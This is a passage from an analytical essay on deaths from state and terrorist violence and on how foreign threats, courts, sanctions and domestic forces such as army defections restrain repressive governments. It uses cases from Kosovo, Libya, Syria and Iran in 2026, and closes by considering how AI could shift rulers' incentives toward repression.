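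The latest figures fit that pattern. Uppsala University's *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states* (2026) reports about 76,500 one-sided deaths in 2025, the most since 1994. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, attributes almost 5,900 of them to governments, leaving roughly 70,600 to nonstate groups. The main reason for the rise was the massacre of civilians in El Fasher, Sudan, after a paramilitary force captured the city. An army that can take a city has little in common with a hidden terrorist cell, so these deaths are weak evidence about the private groups that worry Hendrycks and colleagues.

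The government share of deaths also varies widely from year to year. In *Organized violence 1989–2020, with a special emphasis on Syria*, Pettersson, Davies and colleagues attribute just under 900 of about 5,000 deaths to governments in 2019, and more than 3,000 of almost 7,700 in 2020. ACLED, a monitoring group that records violent events one by one, finds that state forces now account for 35 percent of violence against civilians, up from 20 percent in 2020. A single massacre can dominate a count of deaths but barely changes a count of events, which may explain why ACLED's government share is so much higher than Uppsala's for 2025.

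Some government killings happen abroad. Much of the increase in 2020 came from Eritrean troops in Ethiopia, who killed at least 750 civilians in the town of Axum in about a day. Rwanda's forces have repeatedly killed civilians in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

Tanzania's government barred the main opposition party from the October 2025 election and then claimed almost 98 percent of the vote. According to UCDP's *Government of Tanzania*, security forces killed at least 1,000 civilians in the days that followed, during protests and while enforcing a curfew. Opposition parties and some NGOs put the toll between 3,500 and 10,000, but nobody has verified those claims. Even 1,000 deaths is about a sixth of all the one-sided killing by governments that UCDP recorded that year.

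### Deaths from terrorism

The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index Briefing 2026* (2026) counts 5,582 deaths from terrorism in 2025, the lowest figure since 2007 and about half the peak of 10,882 in 2015.

Other researchers count far more terrorism deaths. The Global Terrorism Database at the University of Maryland lists over 44,000 for 2014 and about 20,300 for 2019. These totals include the attackers' own deaths, which HSToday puts at 5,460 in 2019. According to Knoema, the database's total for 1970 through 2014 is more than 310,000. Even on this broad count, terrorists killed fewer than half as many people in those 45 years as the Rwandan government and its militias killed in a hundred days.

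| What the figure covers | Period | Deaths | Famine included? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder by governments, of citizens, colonial subjects and foreigners | 1900–1999 | 262 million | Yes, 38 million in China | Rummel |
| Genocide and mass slaughter, at home and abroad | 20th century | 60–150 million | In part | Valentino (*Foreign Affairs* review) |
| Combat deaths in all wars | 20th century | About 41 million | No | Rummel, in Akarinohon |
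| Deaths in conflicts involving at least one state | 1989–2025 | About 2.6 million | No | Our World in Data |
| One-sided violence by governments and organized groups | 1989–2025 | About 1.3 million | No | Our World in Data |
| Rwandan genocide, also part of the row above | 1994 | 759,800 | No | UCDP |
| One-sided violence by governments, at home and abroad | 2025 | Almost 5,900 | No | Rustad |
| One-sided violence by nonstate groups | 2025 | About 70,600 | No | Rustad |
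| Terrorism, broad count including attackers | 1970–2014 | More than 310,000 | No | Knoema |
| Terrorism, narrower count | 2025 | 5,582 | No | Institute for Economics & Peace |

Adding the rows together would count some people twice. For instance, Uppsala's researchers include massacres by groups such as Islamic State, and many of those victims probably appear in the terrorism figures too.

In 2025 terrorists killed almost as many people as governments did through one-sided violence. The long-run difference comes from rare episodes in which a government kills hundreds of thousands or millions of people, so a typical year is a poor guide to the danger from states.

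State violence also helps terrorist groups recruit, so it may contribute to some of the harm from terrorism. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that 71 percent of recruits to violent extremist groups in sub-Saharan Africa named human rights abuse by state security forces as the tipping point for joining.

### Which governments kill?

Rummel concluded that democracies are the least likely to kill their own people. Eck and Hultman found that autocratic governments commit more one-sided violence than other governments, though rebels kill more civilians in democracies. *Political violence in democracies* (2025) treats it as well established that democracies experience less political violence than autocracies, but says scholars have neglected the violence that does occur in democracies.

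Valentino argues that regime type matters much less than most people assume. In his account, small groups of powerful leaders use mass killing to pursue their goals or counter threats to their power, often without active support from the wider society. This could be true even if most governments that kill 50,000 people in five years are autocracies. Most autocracies never kill that many, so knowing that a government is autocratic is weak evidence that it will.

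If Valentino is right, these leaders weigh gains against losses, so a sufficiently credible threat could in principle restrain them.

Rummel's colonial revision complicates his conclusion. Britain and France had elected governments at home for much of the time they ruled colonial subjects who had no vote. Democracy may protect voters much more than it protects other people under the same government's control.

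### What past deaths cannot show

Terrorists have so far used weak weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 percent of attacks in the last decade. Most groups have shown little interest in biological weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, partly because these are hard to make and might kill the groups' own supporters.

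One exception was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with many scientists and engineers, which sought to make biological weapons and had limited success. CSIS worries most about cults and nihilistic individuals, who have no supporters to protect. It expects AI to make unskilled attackers modestly more competent, and expects laboratory skill and materials to remain serious obstacles. But it also notes that advanced models increasingly outperform trained experts at tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

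Terrorism could pose a large risk even if its past death toll is low. Suppose a terrorist group had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of releasing a pathogen that killed 10 million people. The expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, nearly twice the number that terrorism caused in 2025. Yet there would be a 95 percent chance of going fifty years without such an attack (0.999^50 ≈ 0.95). These numbers are invented, but half a century of terrorism data could not rule them out.

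The record of state killing is no better a guide to what a government with AI would do. Mass killing has usually required many participants. Tufts University estimates that 175,000 to 210,000 Hutu civilians, some under threat of death, took part in the Rwandan genocide, in addition to the army and the militias. If machines could do much of that work, a ruler would need fewer accomplices, and the historical toll could understate the danger. But a government that could find and stop its opponents early might kill fewer people than past dictatorships, while leaving its population less free.

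## Have outside threats stopped governments from harming their own people?

Outside threats have sometimes given people partial protection from their own government, but seldom for long. Slobodan Milošević pulled back some of his forces in Kosovo in 1998 when NATO threatened to bomb, but his forces were killing civilians again within months. Bashar al-Assad handed over most of Syria's chemical weapons after the United States threatened to strike in 2013, then went on killing civilians, mainly with other weapons.

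The historical record probably makes threats look less effective than they are. If a ruler quietly drops plans for a massacre because he fears foreign bombing, historians have nothing to study. In the four best-known recent cases, outsiders threatened force after repression had already begun. Getting a ruler to stop is usually harder than persuading him not to start, because he has to back down in public.

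### Kosovo and Libya

In 1998 Serbian forces were fighting the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), a rebel group from Kosovo's Albanian majority, and had driven hundreds of thousands of villagers from their homes. NATO authorized air strikes on October 13. Milošević, the Yugoslav president, agreed to withdraw part of his forces and admit unarmed foreign monitors, and many villagers went home before winter. But KLA fighters moved into positions that the Serbs had left, and Serbian offensives resumed. In January 1999 Serbian forces killed about 45 Albanians in the village of Račak.

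Western governments then demanded that NATO troops enter Kosovo. Milošević refused, and NATO began bombing on March 24. Over the next 78 days his forces drove about 850,000 people out of the province. Using overlapping lists of victims, Patrick Ball and colleagues estimated in 2002 that about 10,000 Albanians died in those months. They found that the killings came in waves that did not follow the timing of NATO's strikes or the KLA's attacks, which points to an organized Serbian campaign. Their finding does not show whether Milošević would have ordered that campaign if NATO had stayed out. In June he gave in and withdrew his forces, and most of the refugees soon returned. The October threat had delayed the repression by a few months, and the bombing ended it only after most of the harm was done.

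Muammar Gaddafi had much less time to respond. Protests in Libya turned into an armed revolt in February 2011, and by mid-March his troops were approaching the rebel city of Benghazi. On March 17 he promised to show no mercy to those who resisted, though he also offered to spare anyone who laid down arms. That same day, the UN Security Council authorized force to protect civilians. Libya's foreign minister announced a ceasefire the next day, but the troops kept advancing, and French aircraft attacked them on March 19.

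Whether the 2011 intervention in Libya prevented a massacre is disputed. Alan Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas, argued in 2013 that Gaddafi's forces had not massacred civilians in the towns they had already retaken, and that the war was nearly over. He estimated that the intervention made the war about six times as long and seven to ten times as deadly. A British House of Commons committee concluded in 2016 that the evidence did not support the claim that Gaddafi would have ordered a massacre in Benghazi. Both conclusions depend on guessing how Gaddafi would have treated Benghazi, which had led the revolt, and his conduct in smaller towns is weak evidence of that.

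The way the war ended made later threats less effective. NATO kept bombing until October, when rebels captured and killed Gaddafi. Russia and China, which had abstained in the Security Council, complained that a mandate to protect civilians had become a war to overthrow a government, and they vetoed resolutions on Syria from that autumn on. Other rulers could also conclude that halting the violence would not save them, and a deterrent threat works only if its target expects to be spared for complying.

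### Syria's chemical weapons

President Obama said in August 2012 that using chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a red line. A year later, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, outside Damascus. The American government estimated that 1,429 people died, though other estimates were lower. Obama prepared to strike but then asked for approval from Congress, which he looked unlikely to get. Before any vote, Russia and the United States reached a deal under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tons of declared chemicals. The last of them left the country in June 2014.

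No other threat in these cases achieved as much without being carried out. But Assad's government kept some sarin and also began using chlorine, which no country can be expected to give up because it needs chlorine to purify water. In a 2019 study, Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin counted 336 chemical attacks in Syria. They attributed about 98 percent of these to the government and its allies, and found that around 90 percent came after the Ghouta attack.

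A sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase involved. A year later, a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma, and American, British and French forces struck three chemical weapons sites. Reports of chemical attacks then became rare. The strikes may have deterred further attacks, but Assad's government had by then recaptured most of the rebel areas near Damascus and had less use for gas.

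These threats made it riskier for Assad to use gas, but none of them covered bombs, sieges or prisons. The UN human rights office estimated that the war killed about 307,000 civilians in its first ten years. Gas killed at most a few thousand of them.

### Iran in January 2026

The American threat to Iran was broader, because it covered the killing of peaceful protesters by any means. The United States had also bombed Iranian nuclear sites six months earlier, so Iran's leaders had more reason than most to take the threat seriously.

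Protests began in Iran on December 28, 2025, after the currency collapsed, and within days security forces were shooting and killing protesters. On January 2 President Trump wrote that if Iran killed peaceful protesters, the United States would "come to their rescue" and was "locked and loaded". Axios' *Trump threatens military force if Iran kills protesters* (2026) reports that Iranian officials responded by threatening American soldiers and bases in the region.

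The killing then became much worse. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026), Ali Khamenei, then Supreme Leader, said on January 3 that "rioters" must be put in their place. On the evening of January 8 the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines, and deaths rose sharply soon after. The next day Iran's National Security Council reportedly ordered security forces to act "without any restraint". Witnesses saw them fire rifles and heavy machine guns into crowds.

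Nobody has a reliable total for the dead. Sato (2026), in *Situation of human rights in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, a report she wrote as the UN's special rapporteur on the country, compares the available figures:

| Source of the figure | Deaths | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government, January | 3,117 | 690 described as "terrorists", and the rest as civilians and security forces killed by terrorists |
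| Human Rights Activists News Agency, mid-February | 7,015 confirmed | At least 6,508 protesters, with another 11,744 deaths under review |
| Other submissions to the rapporteur | Tens of thousands | Based partly on reports from health workers and from families who visited morgues |

Even the confirmed deaths of protesters exceed the Uppsala researchers' count of one-sided killings by all governments in 2025. The two figures come from different methods, but the comparison gives a sense of how severe the crackdown was.

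Trump's threat therefore failed to prevent the killing, which peaked about a week after he made it. The evidence is less clear for his second red line, the mass execution of prisoners. *Trump says he has been told killings in Iran are stopping* (Bose, 2026) reported on January 14 that Trump attributed this information to "very important sources on the other side" and said he believed there was no plan for large-scale executions. He held off on strikes after receiving these assurances (Rahn, Hubenko and Connor, 2026, *Iran updates*).

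Trump later claimed that Iran had called off 800 hangings. *Iran's top prosecutor denies Trump's claim 800 prisoners were spared execution* (Gambrell, 2026) reports that the prosecutor called this "completely false" and said the judiciary took no instructions from foreign powers. The denial proves little, because an official who had yielded to a foreign threat might well say the same.

Executions did follow, although Sato knew of none linked to the protests when she wrote her report, which covers events up to February. At least 30 people reportedly faced the death penalty at that point. Iran Human Rights' *Mohammad Abbasi Fourteenth January 2026 Protester Executed* (2026) put the number executed at 14 by mid-May. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that UN investigators had counted at least 29 executions by September, five of them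 in public. The threat may have delayed some hangings or prevented others. But even unfair trials take time, and the government had less need for mass executions once gunfire had cleared the streets.

On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed Khamenei, among others. If the threat had been holding back executions, the war would have weakened that deterrent, since a government already under bombardment has less to gain from restraint. The attack also came seven weeks after the worst of the killing and followed failed talks on Iran's nuclear program, so another ruler could reasonably conclude that Khamenei died for enriching uranium and not for killing protesters.

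The war did not rescue the protesters either. In March the UN investigators warned that the war could make repression worse, in a statement carried by the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN Fact-Finding Mission Warns Iran’s Human Rights Crisis Could Worsen* (2026). Their September report also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime through indiscriminate attacks, among them a missile strike on a school in Minab that killed more than 150 people, including about 120 children.

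### Can a promise of rescue lead to more killing?

Threats meant to protect a population can harm it even when nobody carries them out. Kuperman made the best-known version of this argument in 2008, borrowing the term "moral hazard" from insurance, where people covered against a loss may take more risks. He argues that a general expectation of humanitarian intervention encourages vulnerable groups to rebel against governments they cannot defeat alone, and that those governments then retaliate against civilians before help arrives, if it arrives at all.

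In an example with invented numbers, rebels value victory at 100 and would lose 40 in a defeat. Alone they have a 10 percent chance of winning, so the expected value of revolt is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 40, or −26, and they don't revolt. If foreign help would raise their chances to 80 percent, and they think it 50 percent likely to come, their overall chance of winning is 45 percent. The expected value of revolt becomes 45 − 22, or 23, so they fight. Half the time no help comes, and they face the army with the same 10 percent chance that had deterred them before.

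Kosovo is Kuperman's strongest case. Hashim Thaçi, a KLA leader, later told the BBC that the group had known its attacks would bring retaliation against civilians. Kuperman interviewed leaders in Bosnia and Kosovo and concluded that the hope of outside intervention had influenced their decision to fight. He recommends that outsiders refuse to help armed rebels unless the government's response is grossly disproportionate, and that they reward peaceful movements.

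Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams replied in 2012 that intervention is too rare and unpredictable for rebels to count on, and that people rebel for many other reasons. They also argued that the evidence did not show a general rise in rebellion as the idea of a duty to protect populations spread. This is a good reply to the claim that moral hazard drives civil war in general, but it doesn't answer the case of Kosovo, where the rebels themselves described counting on intervention. In a formal model published in 2013, Andrew Kydd and Scott Straus found that intervention can make war more likely and still reduce atrocities. The result depends partly on how strongly the outsider favors the rebels, since a neutral outsider encourages them less.

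The protests in Iran began five days before Trump's first threat, so the threat did not start them. It may have helped them grow, and Axios noted at the time that it might also help Tehran blame the unrest on foreign enemies. Later in January, Trump told Iranians that "help is on the way" (Associated Press, 2026), but the worst nights of killing were already over. That promise could have put more people in danger only if the protests had continued on the same scale.

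### Courts, sanctions and public shaming

Most outside pressure does not involve force, and milder measures are common enough for researchers to compare many countries statistically. These comparisons are difficult because governments do not receive the measures at random. Outsiders impose sanctions on a country when repression is already getting worse, so repression may keep rising afterward even if the sanctions do no harm. Treaties have the opposite problem, since a ruler planning a massacre has good reason not to join a court that might try him.

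In a 2016 study of the International Criminal Court, Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons used the Uppsala counts of one-sided violence from 1989 to 2011 in countries with a history of civil war. Governments killed fewer civilians after their countries joined the court, and also when its prosecutors became more active. The effect on rebels was more limited and appeared mainly among groups that wanted international recognition. Jo and Simmons attribute the results both to fear of prosecution and to the wider political consequences of being labeled a criminal. They tried to correct for better-behaved governments being more likely to join, though no such correction is complete. In 2018, Benjamin Appel used other statistical methods and also found that leaders of member states committed fewer abuses than leaders elsewhere.

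Prosecution can also make a guilty ruler harder to remove. Daniel Krcmaric found that leaders responsible for atrocities became much less likely to go into exile after 1998, when Britain's arrest of the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet showed that retirement abroad was no longer safe. His research suggests that the threat of trial discourages some leaders from committing atrocities but gives those who have already committed them a reason to keep fighting.

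The United States, China and Russia have not joined the International Criminal Court. The UN Security Council can refer crimes in nonmember countries to the court, as it did with Libya, but each of the three could veto a referral of its own case. So although the court has some effect on weaker governments, it has little power over those most likely to control the strongest AI.

Even against weaker governments, the International Criminal Court depends on local politics. In March 2025, the Philippines arrested its former president Rodrigo Duterte and sent him to The Hague over thousands of killings in his war on drugs. The arrest came after his family had fallen out with his successor's.

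In a 2010 study of human rights trials, Hunjoon Kim and Kathryn Sikkink compared 100 countries that had gone through a political transition. They covered 1980 to 2004 and measured repression on a scale that combines torture, political imprisonment, disappearances and killings by the state. Countries that prosecuted officials had less repression afterwards, especially if they kept prosecuting for several years. Trials in neighboring countries also seemed to help, which suggests that officials notice what happens to their counterparts across the border. But most of these trials took place in the country's own courts after a change of regime, so they are better evidence that a new government can restrain its police than that foreigners can restrain a dictator.

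The evidence on sanctions is less encouraging. Dursun Peksen (2009) used data on many countries from 1981 to 2000 and found that torture, disappearances, political imprisonment and extrajudicial killing increased under economic sanctions. Broad sanctions did more damage than limited ones, and those imposed by several countries did more than those imposed by one. Sanctions were associated with worse treatment even when their stated purpose was to improve human rights. Peksen argues that rulers pass the economic hardship on to the public while keeping their own supporters comfortable, and then repress the resulting discontent.

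Jerg Gutmann, Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier disputed this in 2020. They modeled how the United States chooses which countries to sanction, as well as what happens to people there afterwards. After accounting for that choice, they found no harmful effect on basic human rights or on political and civil rights, and some sign of a benefit for women's rights. Their criticism of the earlier work is persuasive, because countries that attract sanctions were usually in trouble already. But the lack of clear harm does not show that sanctions protect people.

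Researchers also disagree about the effects of public criticism. Emilie Hafner-Burton (2008) examined 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 and measured criticism by UN bodies, Amnesty International and the news media. Criticized governments often made small improvements in political rights, such as holding elections, but state violence usually continued and sometimes increased. She suggests that some rulers make visible reforms while using terror to cancel out their effects.

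Matthew Krain reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2012. He studied only genocides and mass political killings under way between 1976 and 2008, and found that criticism reduced their severity. Both results may be right, since a government can have reason to reduce a highly visible massacre but none to stop routine torture. Krain's cases also start from extreme levels of violence, which tend to fall eventually whatever outsiders do.

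Rochelle Terman's *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) helps explain why criticism so often achieves little. She argues that governments criticize their rivals most readily, although a rival's criticism is easy to dismiss and can make defiance popular at home. Allies have more influence but use it less often. The exchange between Washington and Tehran fits this pattern.

### Why the chemical weapons ban applies inside a country

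Syria's disarmament was possible partly because of an unusual treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention. The earlier Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but it did not clearly apply to a government's attacks on its own people. When Iraqi forces gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, killing several thousand people, Iraq suffered no serious penalty, and the Reagan administration opposed a sanctions bill in Congress. The Convention, which came into force in 1997, covers such attacks because its 193 member states promise never to use chemical weapons "under any circumstances". Inspectors can also visit their facilities.

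Governments had several reasons to accept a rule that applied inside their own territory. A stockpile of sarin threatens neighboring countries, so a ban on possessing it protects them as well as the state's own population. Its use leaves traces in soil and blood, and there is no gradual scale from an acceptable amount to an unacceptable one. A government that gives it up loses little, because an army with artillery and aircraft can kill more people without it. The extra gain from using gas (B in the deterrence inequality) was small, so even a doubtful threat could outweigh it.

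The treaty is much more permissive about tear gas and other riot control agents, which are chemicals whose irritating effects wear off soon after exposure. It bans them as a method of warfare but allows them for law enforcement, so a government's police may use them on its own citizens.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas in war but allows police to use it, for two reasons. Soldiers under attack can't easily tell tear gas from something deadlier and may retaliate with worse, while protesters have no chemical weapons to retaliate with. Police forces everywhere also relied on tear gas, and many governments would have refused to sign a treaty that took it away.

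The Chemical Weapons Convention's exemption for law enforcement became a problem in 2002, when Russian forces pumped an anesthetic gas into a Moscow theater where Chechen militants were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 120 hostages died, mostly from the gas, and Russia faced no penalty under the convention. Members did not decide until 2021, over Russian objections, that spraying chemicals of this type is inconsistent with law enforcement.

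### Could similar threats cover AI surveillance?

Surveillance has few of the features that made the ban on sarin workable. It leaves no residue, rarely endangers neighboring countries and looks much like ordinary policing. Assad could keep fighting without most of his sarin, but a ruler who fears his own people may value surveillance more than almost any other tool he has.

For the purposes of a ban, AI resembles chlorine more than nerve agents. Inspectors could remove Syria's nerve agents because the country had no peaceful need for them, but they had to leave its chlorine, which has civilian uses. Governments will also keep computing power, cameras and general-purpose AI models, so a ban would have to cover particular uses, and outsiders would have to learn what a police ministry does with equipment it may legally own. Governments negotiating such a ban would probably also demand an exemption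 for law enforcement, as they did for tear gas, and for surveillance that exemption could cover nearly everything the ban was supposed to prevent.

In October 2019 the United States restricted American exports to eight Chinese technology companies, including the camera maker Hikvision and the AI company SenseTime, because of their role in the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. This showed that a foreign government could identify and penalize suppliers of surveillance technology. But the penalty fell mainly on the companies, and China could continue to buy from them.

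Threats might work better against what a government does with the information it collects. Satellites can photograph large detention camps, and a government would find it about as hard to deny that its drones fired on a crowd as to deny a gas attack. A ban on letting AI systems select and kill people during protests would have a clearer threshold than a ban on "abusive surveillance". But it would not help people who stay away from protests because they know the police can identify them.

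### Staying in power by legal means

Foreign governments have fairly regularly penalized one domestic political act, the military coup. American law cuts off most aid when soldiers overthrow an elected government, and the African Union suspends the country, as it did with Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger. Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans found that most successful coups after 1991 led to competitive elections, whereas earlier ones usually had not. They attribute much of this change to pressure from Western donors. The juntas in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have since shown how a government can resist such pressure, especially if it finds other foreign partners.

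A sitting president can usually avoid these penalties by changing the rules. Mila Versteeg and colleagues (2020) studied 234 leaders in 106 countries since 2000 and found that about a third of those who reached the end of their permitted term tried to stay. Most tried to amend the constitution, and others used friendly courts, a new constitution or a loyal successor. None simply ignored the constitution. When they failed, it was usually because the public at home resisted.

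Foreign governments and regional bodies have tended to penalize coups more than leaders who extend their own rule. Niger is a partial exception. After President Mamadou Tandja dissolved parliament and the constitutional court in 2009 and held a referendum to extend his rule, the West African regional bloc suspended the country, but the African Union did so only when soldiers removed him in February 2010. China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, and Russia changed its constitution in 2020 so that Vladimir Putin could run again. Neither change brought foreign penalties comparable to those for a coup. When El Salvador's legislature allowed unlimited presidential reelection in 2025, the US State Department defended the decision as the work of a democratically elected assembly.

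A government could use AI in the same way, to find likely opponents early and discourage them from organizing, while a loyal legislature removes the leader's term limits. The government might never fire on a crowd or cancel an election, so foreign governments would have no coup or massacre to punish.

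## What restrains a government from within, and how could AI weaken it?

Internal restraint is anything inside a country that makes repression risky or damaging for its rulers. Even a ruler with little to fear from foreigners may have a great deal to fear from his own people. They can revolt, go on strike or stop paying taxes, and the soldiers he sends against them can refuse to shoot. Courts and elections can also restrain him, but only if officials and soldiers will enforce a result that goes against the government.

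With internal restraint added to the deterrence inequality, a government refrains from repression when

p × C + I > B

where p × C is still the expected punishment from abroad and I is the expected cost of the reaction at home. To estimate I, a ruler would multiply the probability of each reaction by the damage it would do him, then add up the results for revolt, strikes, lost taxes and disobedient soldiers. Only the extra risk that the crackdown brings should count. A ruler who expects a revolt whether or not he shoots protesters has less reason to hold his fire.

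In the earlier invented example, a crackdown was worth 50 to the government, and its expected losses from military retaliation and sanctions were 40. If the reaction at home adds an expected loss of 20, the total is 60 and the government holds back. If AI then cuts the domestic loss to 5, the total falls to 45 and the government goes ahead with the crackdown, even though foreign governments are as willing to act as before.

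Rulers seem to worry a great deal about domestic opposition. Fisher, Klein and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Authoritarians Keep Telling Us What They Fear. We Should Listen* that authoritarian governments fear independent media, civil society and tools for evading censorship more than military strikes or sanctions. Rulers also have reason to fear their own armies. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) cite a finding, in their review of formal models of dictatorship, that the military was involved in almost half of the leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008.

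### The threat of revolution

*Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, sets out the best-known model of how the fear of revolt constrains rulers. In the model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. A revolution would let the poor take over the whole economy but would destroy part of it. In the simplest version, the poor gain from revolution if the share of income that goes to the rich is larger than the share the revolution would destroy.

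Suppose the country produces 100 a year, of which the rich get 60 and the poor 40. If a revolution would permanently destroy 30 percent of output, the poor would have the remaining 70 a year, so they would gain by revolting. If it would destroy 70 percent, they would have only 30 and would lose by revolting.

The elite could try to buy off the poor, but the poor can organize a revolt only occasionally, perhaps during a recession or after a lost war. Once the danger passes, the elite has no reason to keep sharing its income. If the poor can threaten revolution in one year out of ten, and the elite hands over everything it earns in that year, the poor still average only 46 a year over the decade, well below the 70 they could get by revolting. A promise to share more later won't prevent a revolt, because the poor know the elite could break it.

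Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this is why elites sometimes give up power. Extending the vote makes the promise believable because the majority can then set taxes even when there is no threat of unrest. In their account, elites choose repression instead when they would lose less by it than by democracy. One of their examples is Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which widened the right to vote. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that places close to the rural riots of 1830 and 1831 were more likely to elect supporters of reform, which fits the idea that fear of unrest helped to pass the Act.

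AI could change this bargain by making repression cheaper than democracy. It could also make successful organizing rarer, so that the poor could threaten revolution one year in fifty rather than one in ten. But the basic model assumes that repression works once the elite has paid for it, which leaves out a major difficulty for real rulers: finding people who will carry it out.

### The danger of a strong army

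*Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (Svolik 2012) starts from the fact that police and secret services handle everyday repression in most dictatorships but lack the numbers to stop an uprising of several tens of thousands of people, so the ruler needs soldiers to do it. The weapons and privileges that enable soldiers to crush an uprising also enable them to overthrow him. Milan Svolik, a political scientist, calls this difficulty a moral hazard.

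Some rulers respond by keeping the army weak. Tunisia's presidents kept theirs small, poorly equipped and out of politics, and relied on internal security forces. That protected them from coups but left President Ben Ali vulnerable when protests overwhelmed his police in the winter of 2010–11. Svolik writes that the army's chief of staff, General Rachid Ammar, defied an order to help the police, though later accounts dispute whether Ben Ali gave that order. Ben Ali fled the country in January 2011.

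Other rulers give the army what it wants. Egypt's military came to run its own businesses, and in Cuba in 1936 the army chief Fulgencio Batista had Congress remove a president who had criticized the military budget. *Contracting on Violence* (Svolik 2013) finds that soldiers are most likely to intervene in politics when the threat from the public is moderate. A ruler facing little unrest doesn't need the army, and one facing overwhelming unrest concedes whatever the army asks. When unrest is moderate, the ruler and the army each test how far they can push the other, and sometimes one of them misjudges.

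Even security services that have no wish to seize power may serve the ruler badly. Dragu and Gieczewski (2024), in *Strength in Numbers?*, model a ruler who gives a security chief a budget and cannot see how much of it the chief steals. The chief wants the regime to survive because he would lose some of his stolen money if it fell, but he can't keep what he spends on security. In their simple version, a chief who would lose all his stolen money if the regime fell still spends only half of the budget on security. If half of that money would be safe, perhaps in a foreign bank, he spends nothing on security.

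The exact fractions depend on the model's simplifying assumptions, but the problem is real. East Germany's Stasi had more staff per inhabitant than any other secret police force in the world, but Dragu and Gieczewski argue that corruption and other internal problems undermined its ability to suppress the protests of 1989. On October 8 that year, the country's leader, Erich Honecker, and his security minister, Erich Mielke, ordered the mass arrest of opponents, but local Stasi offices ignored the order.

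### When soldiers and police refuse

The next evening in Leipzig, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government. Thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen were waiting, and local hospitals had prepared for casualties. Some militiamen had not reported for duty. Three local Communist Party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. The city's acting party chief called Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer, and let the march go ahead. Honecker lost office nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on November 9.

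In Leipzig, few people openly defied the government. Most hesitated, stayed away or waited for someone else to take responsibility, and that was enough to prevent a crackdown. It also mattered that Soviet troops, who had crushed an East German uprising in 1953, stayed in their barracks in 1989. Foreign troops can suppress protests when local soldiers might not. Svolik notes that 1,200 troops from Saudi Arabia helped save Bahrain's monarchy in 2011.

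In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. Mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for violent ones. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides or stopped obeying orders. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that large nonviolent movements make this more likely because soldiers have friends and relatives in the crowd and do not have to fear for their own lives.

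The link between defections and success partly reflects soldiers abandoning rulers who are already losing. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that only about a third of those in the 2010s had succeeded, and attributed much of the decline to movements being smaller and relying too heavily on street demonstrations.

A few refusals may also change nothing. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors arrested him, other officers took over, and in early June the army killed at least several hundred people. Iran's security forces likewise kept shooting in January 2026. Refusal doesn't reliably protect people, but it has ended regimes that no foreign government was willing to attack.

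### Stopping opponents before they organize

If the police stop a protest movement from forming, soldiers never have to choose between shooting protesters and refusing. Tiberiu Dragu, a political scientist at New York University, and Yonatan Lupu of George Washington University use the term "preventive repression" for surveillance, censorship and anything else a government does to neutralize opponents before they can mobilize. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2020), they ask what happens when new technology makes both preventive repression and protest easier, as mobile phones did.

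Their model has two players, a government and an opposition group. The government chooses how much effort to put into preventive repression, and more effort makes it more likely to stop the opposition from organizing. The opposition chooses how much effort to put into mobilizing, and more effort makes it more likely to bring down the government if it does get organized. Each side chooses without seeing what the other has done. The government wants to stay in power, the opposition wants it to fall, and both find effort costly. So

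probability that the government falls = (1 − S) × G

where S is the probability that the government stops the opposition from organizing, and G is the probability that the opposition wins if it is not stopped.

A government represses more when it expects more effort from the opposition, but the opposition tries less hard when it expects more repression. Dragu and Lupu prove that better technology therefore always increases preventive repression. Technology that makes surveillance easier encourages repression directly, and technology that makes protest easier also encourages it, because the government anticipates a more active opposition. The opposition's effort, however, can rise or fall.

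A small example that meets their assumptions shows how this works. Let S equal the government's effort and G the opposition's, and let an effort of x cost each side x²/2 times its own cost factor. The government's best choice of S is then G divided by its cost factor, and the opposition's best choice of G is (1 − S) divided by its own. Solving the two equations gives the figures below.

| Government's cost factor | Opposition's cost factor | Government stops the opposition (S) | Opposition wins if not stopped (G) | Government falls |
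|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 2 | 2 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 33% | 22% |
| 2 | 1 | 33% | 67% | 44% |

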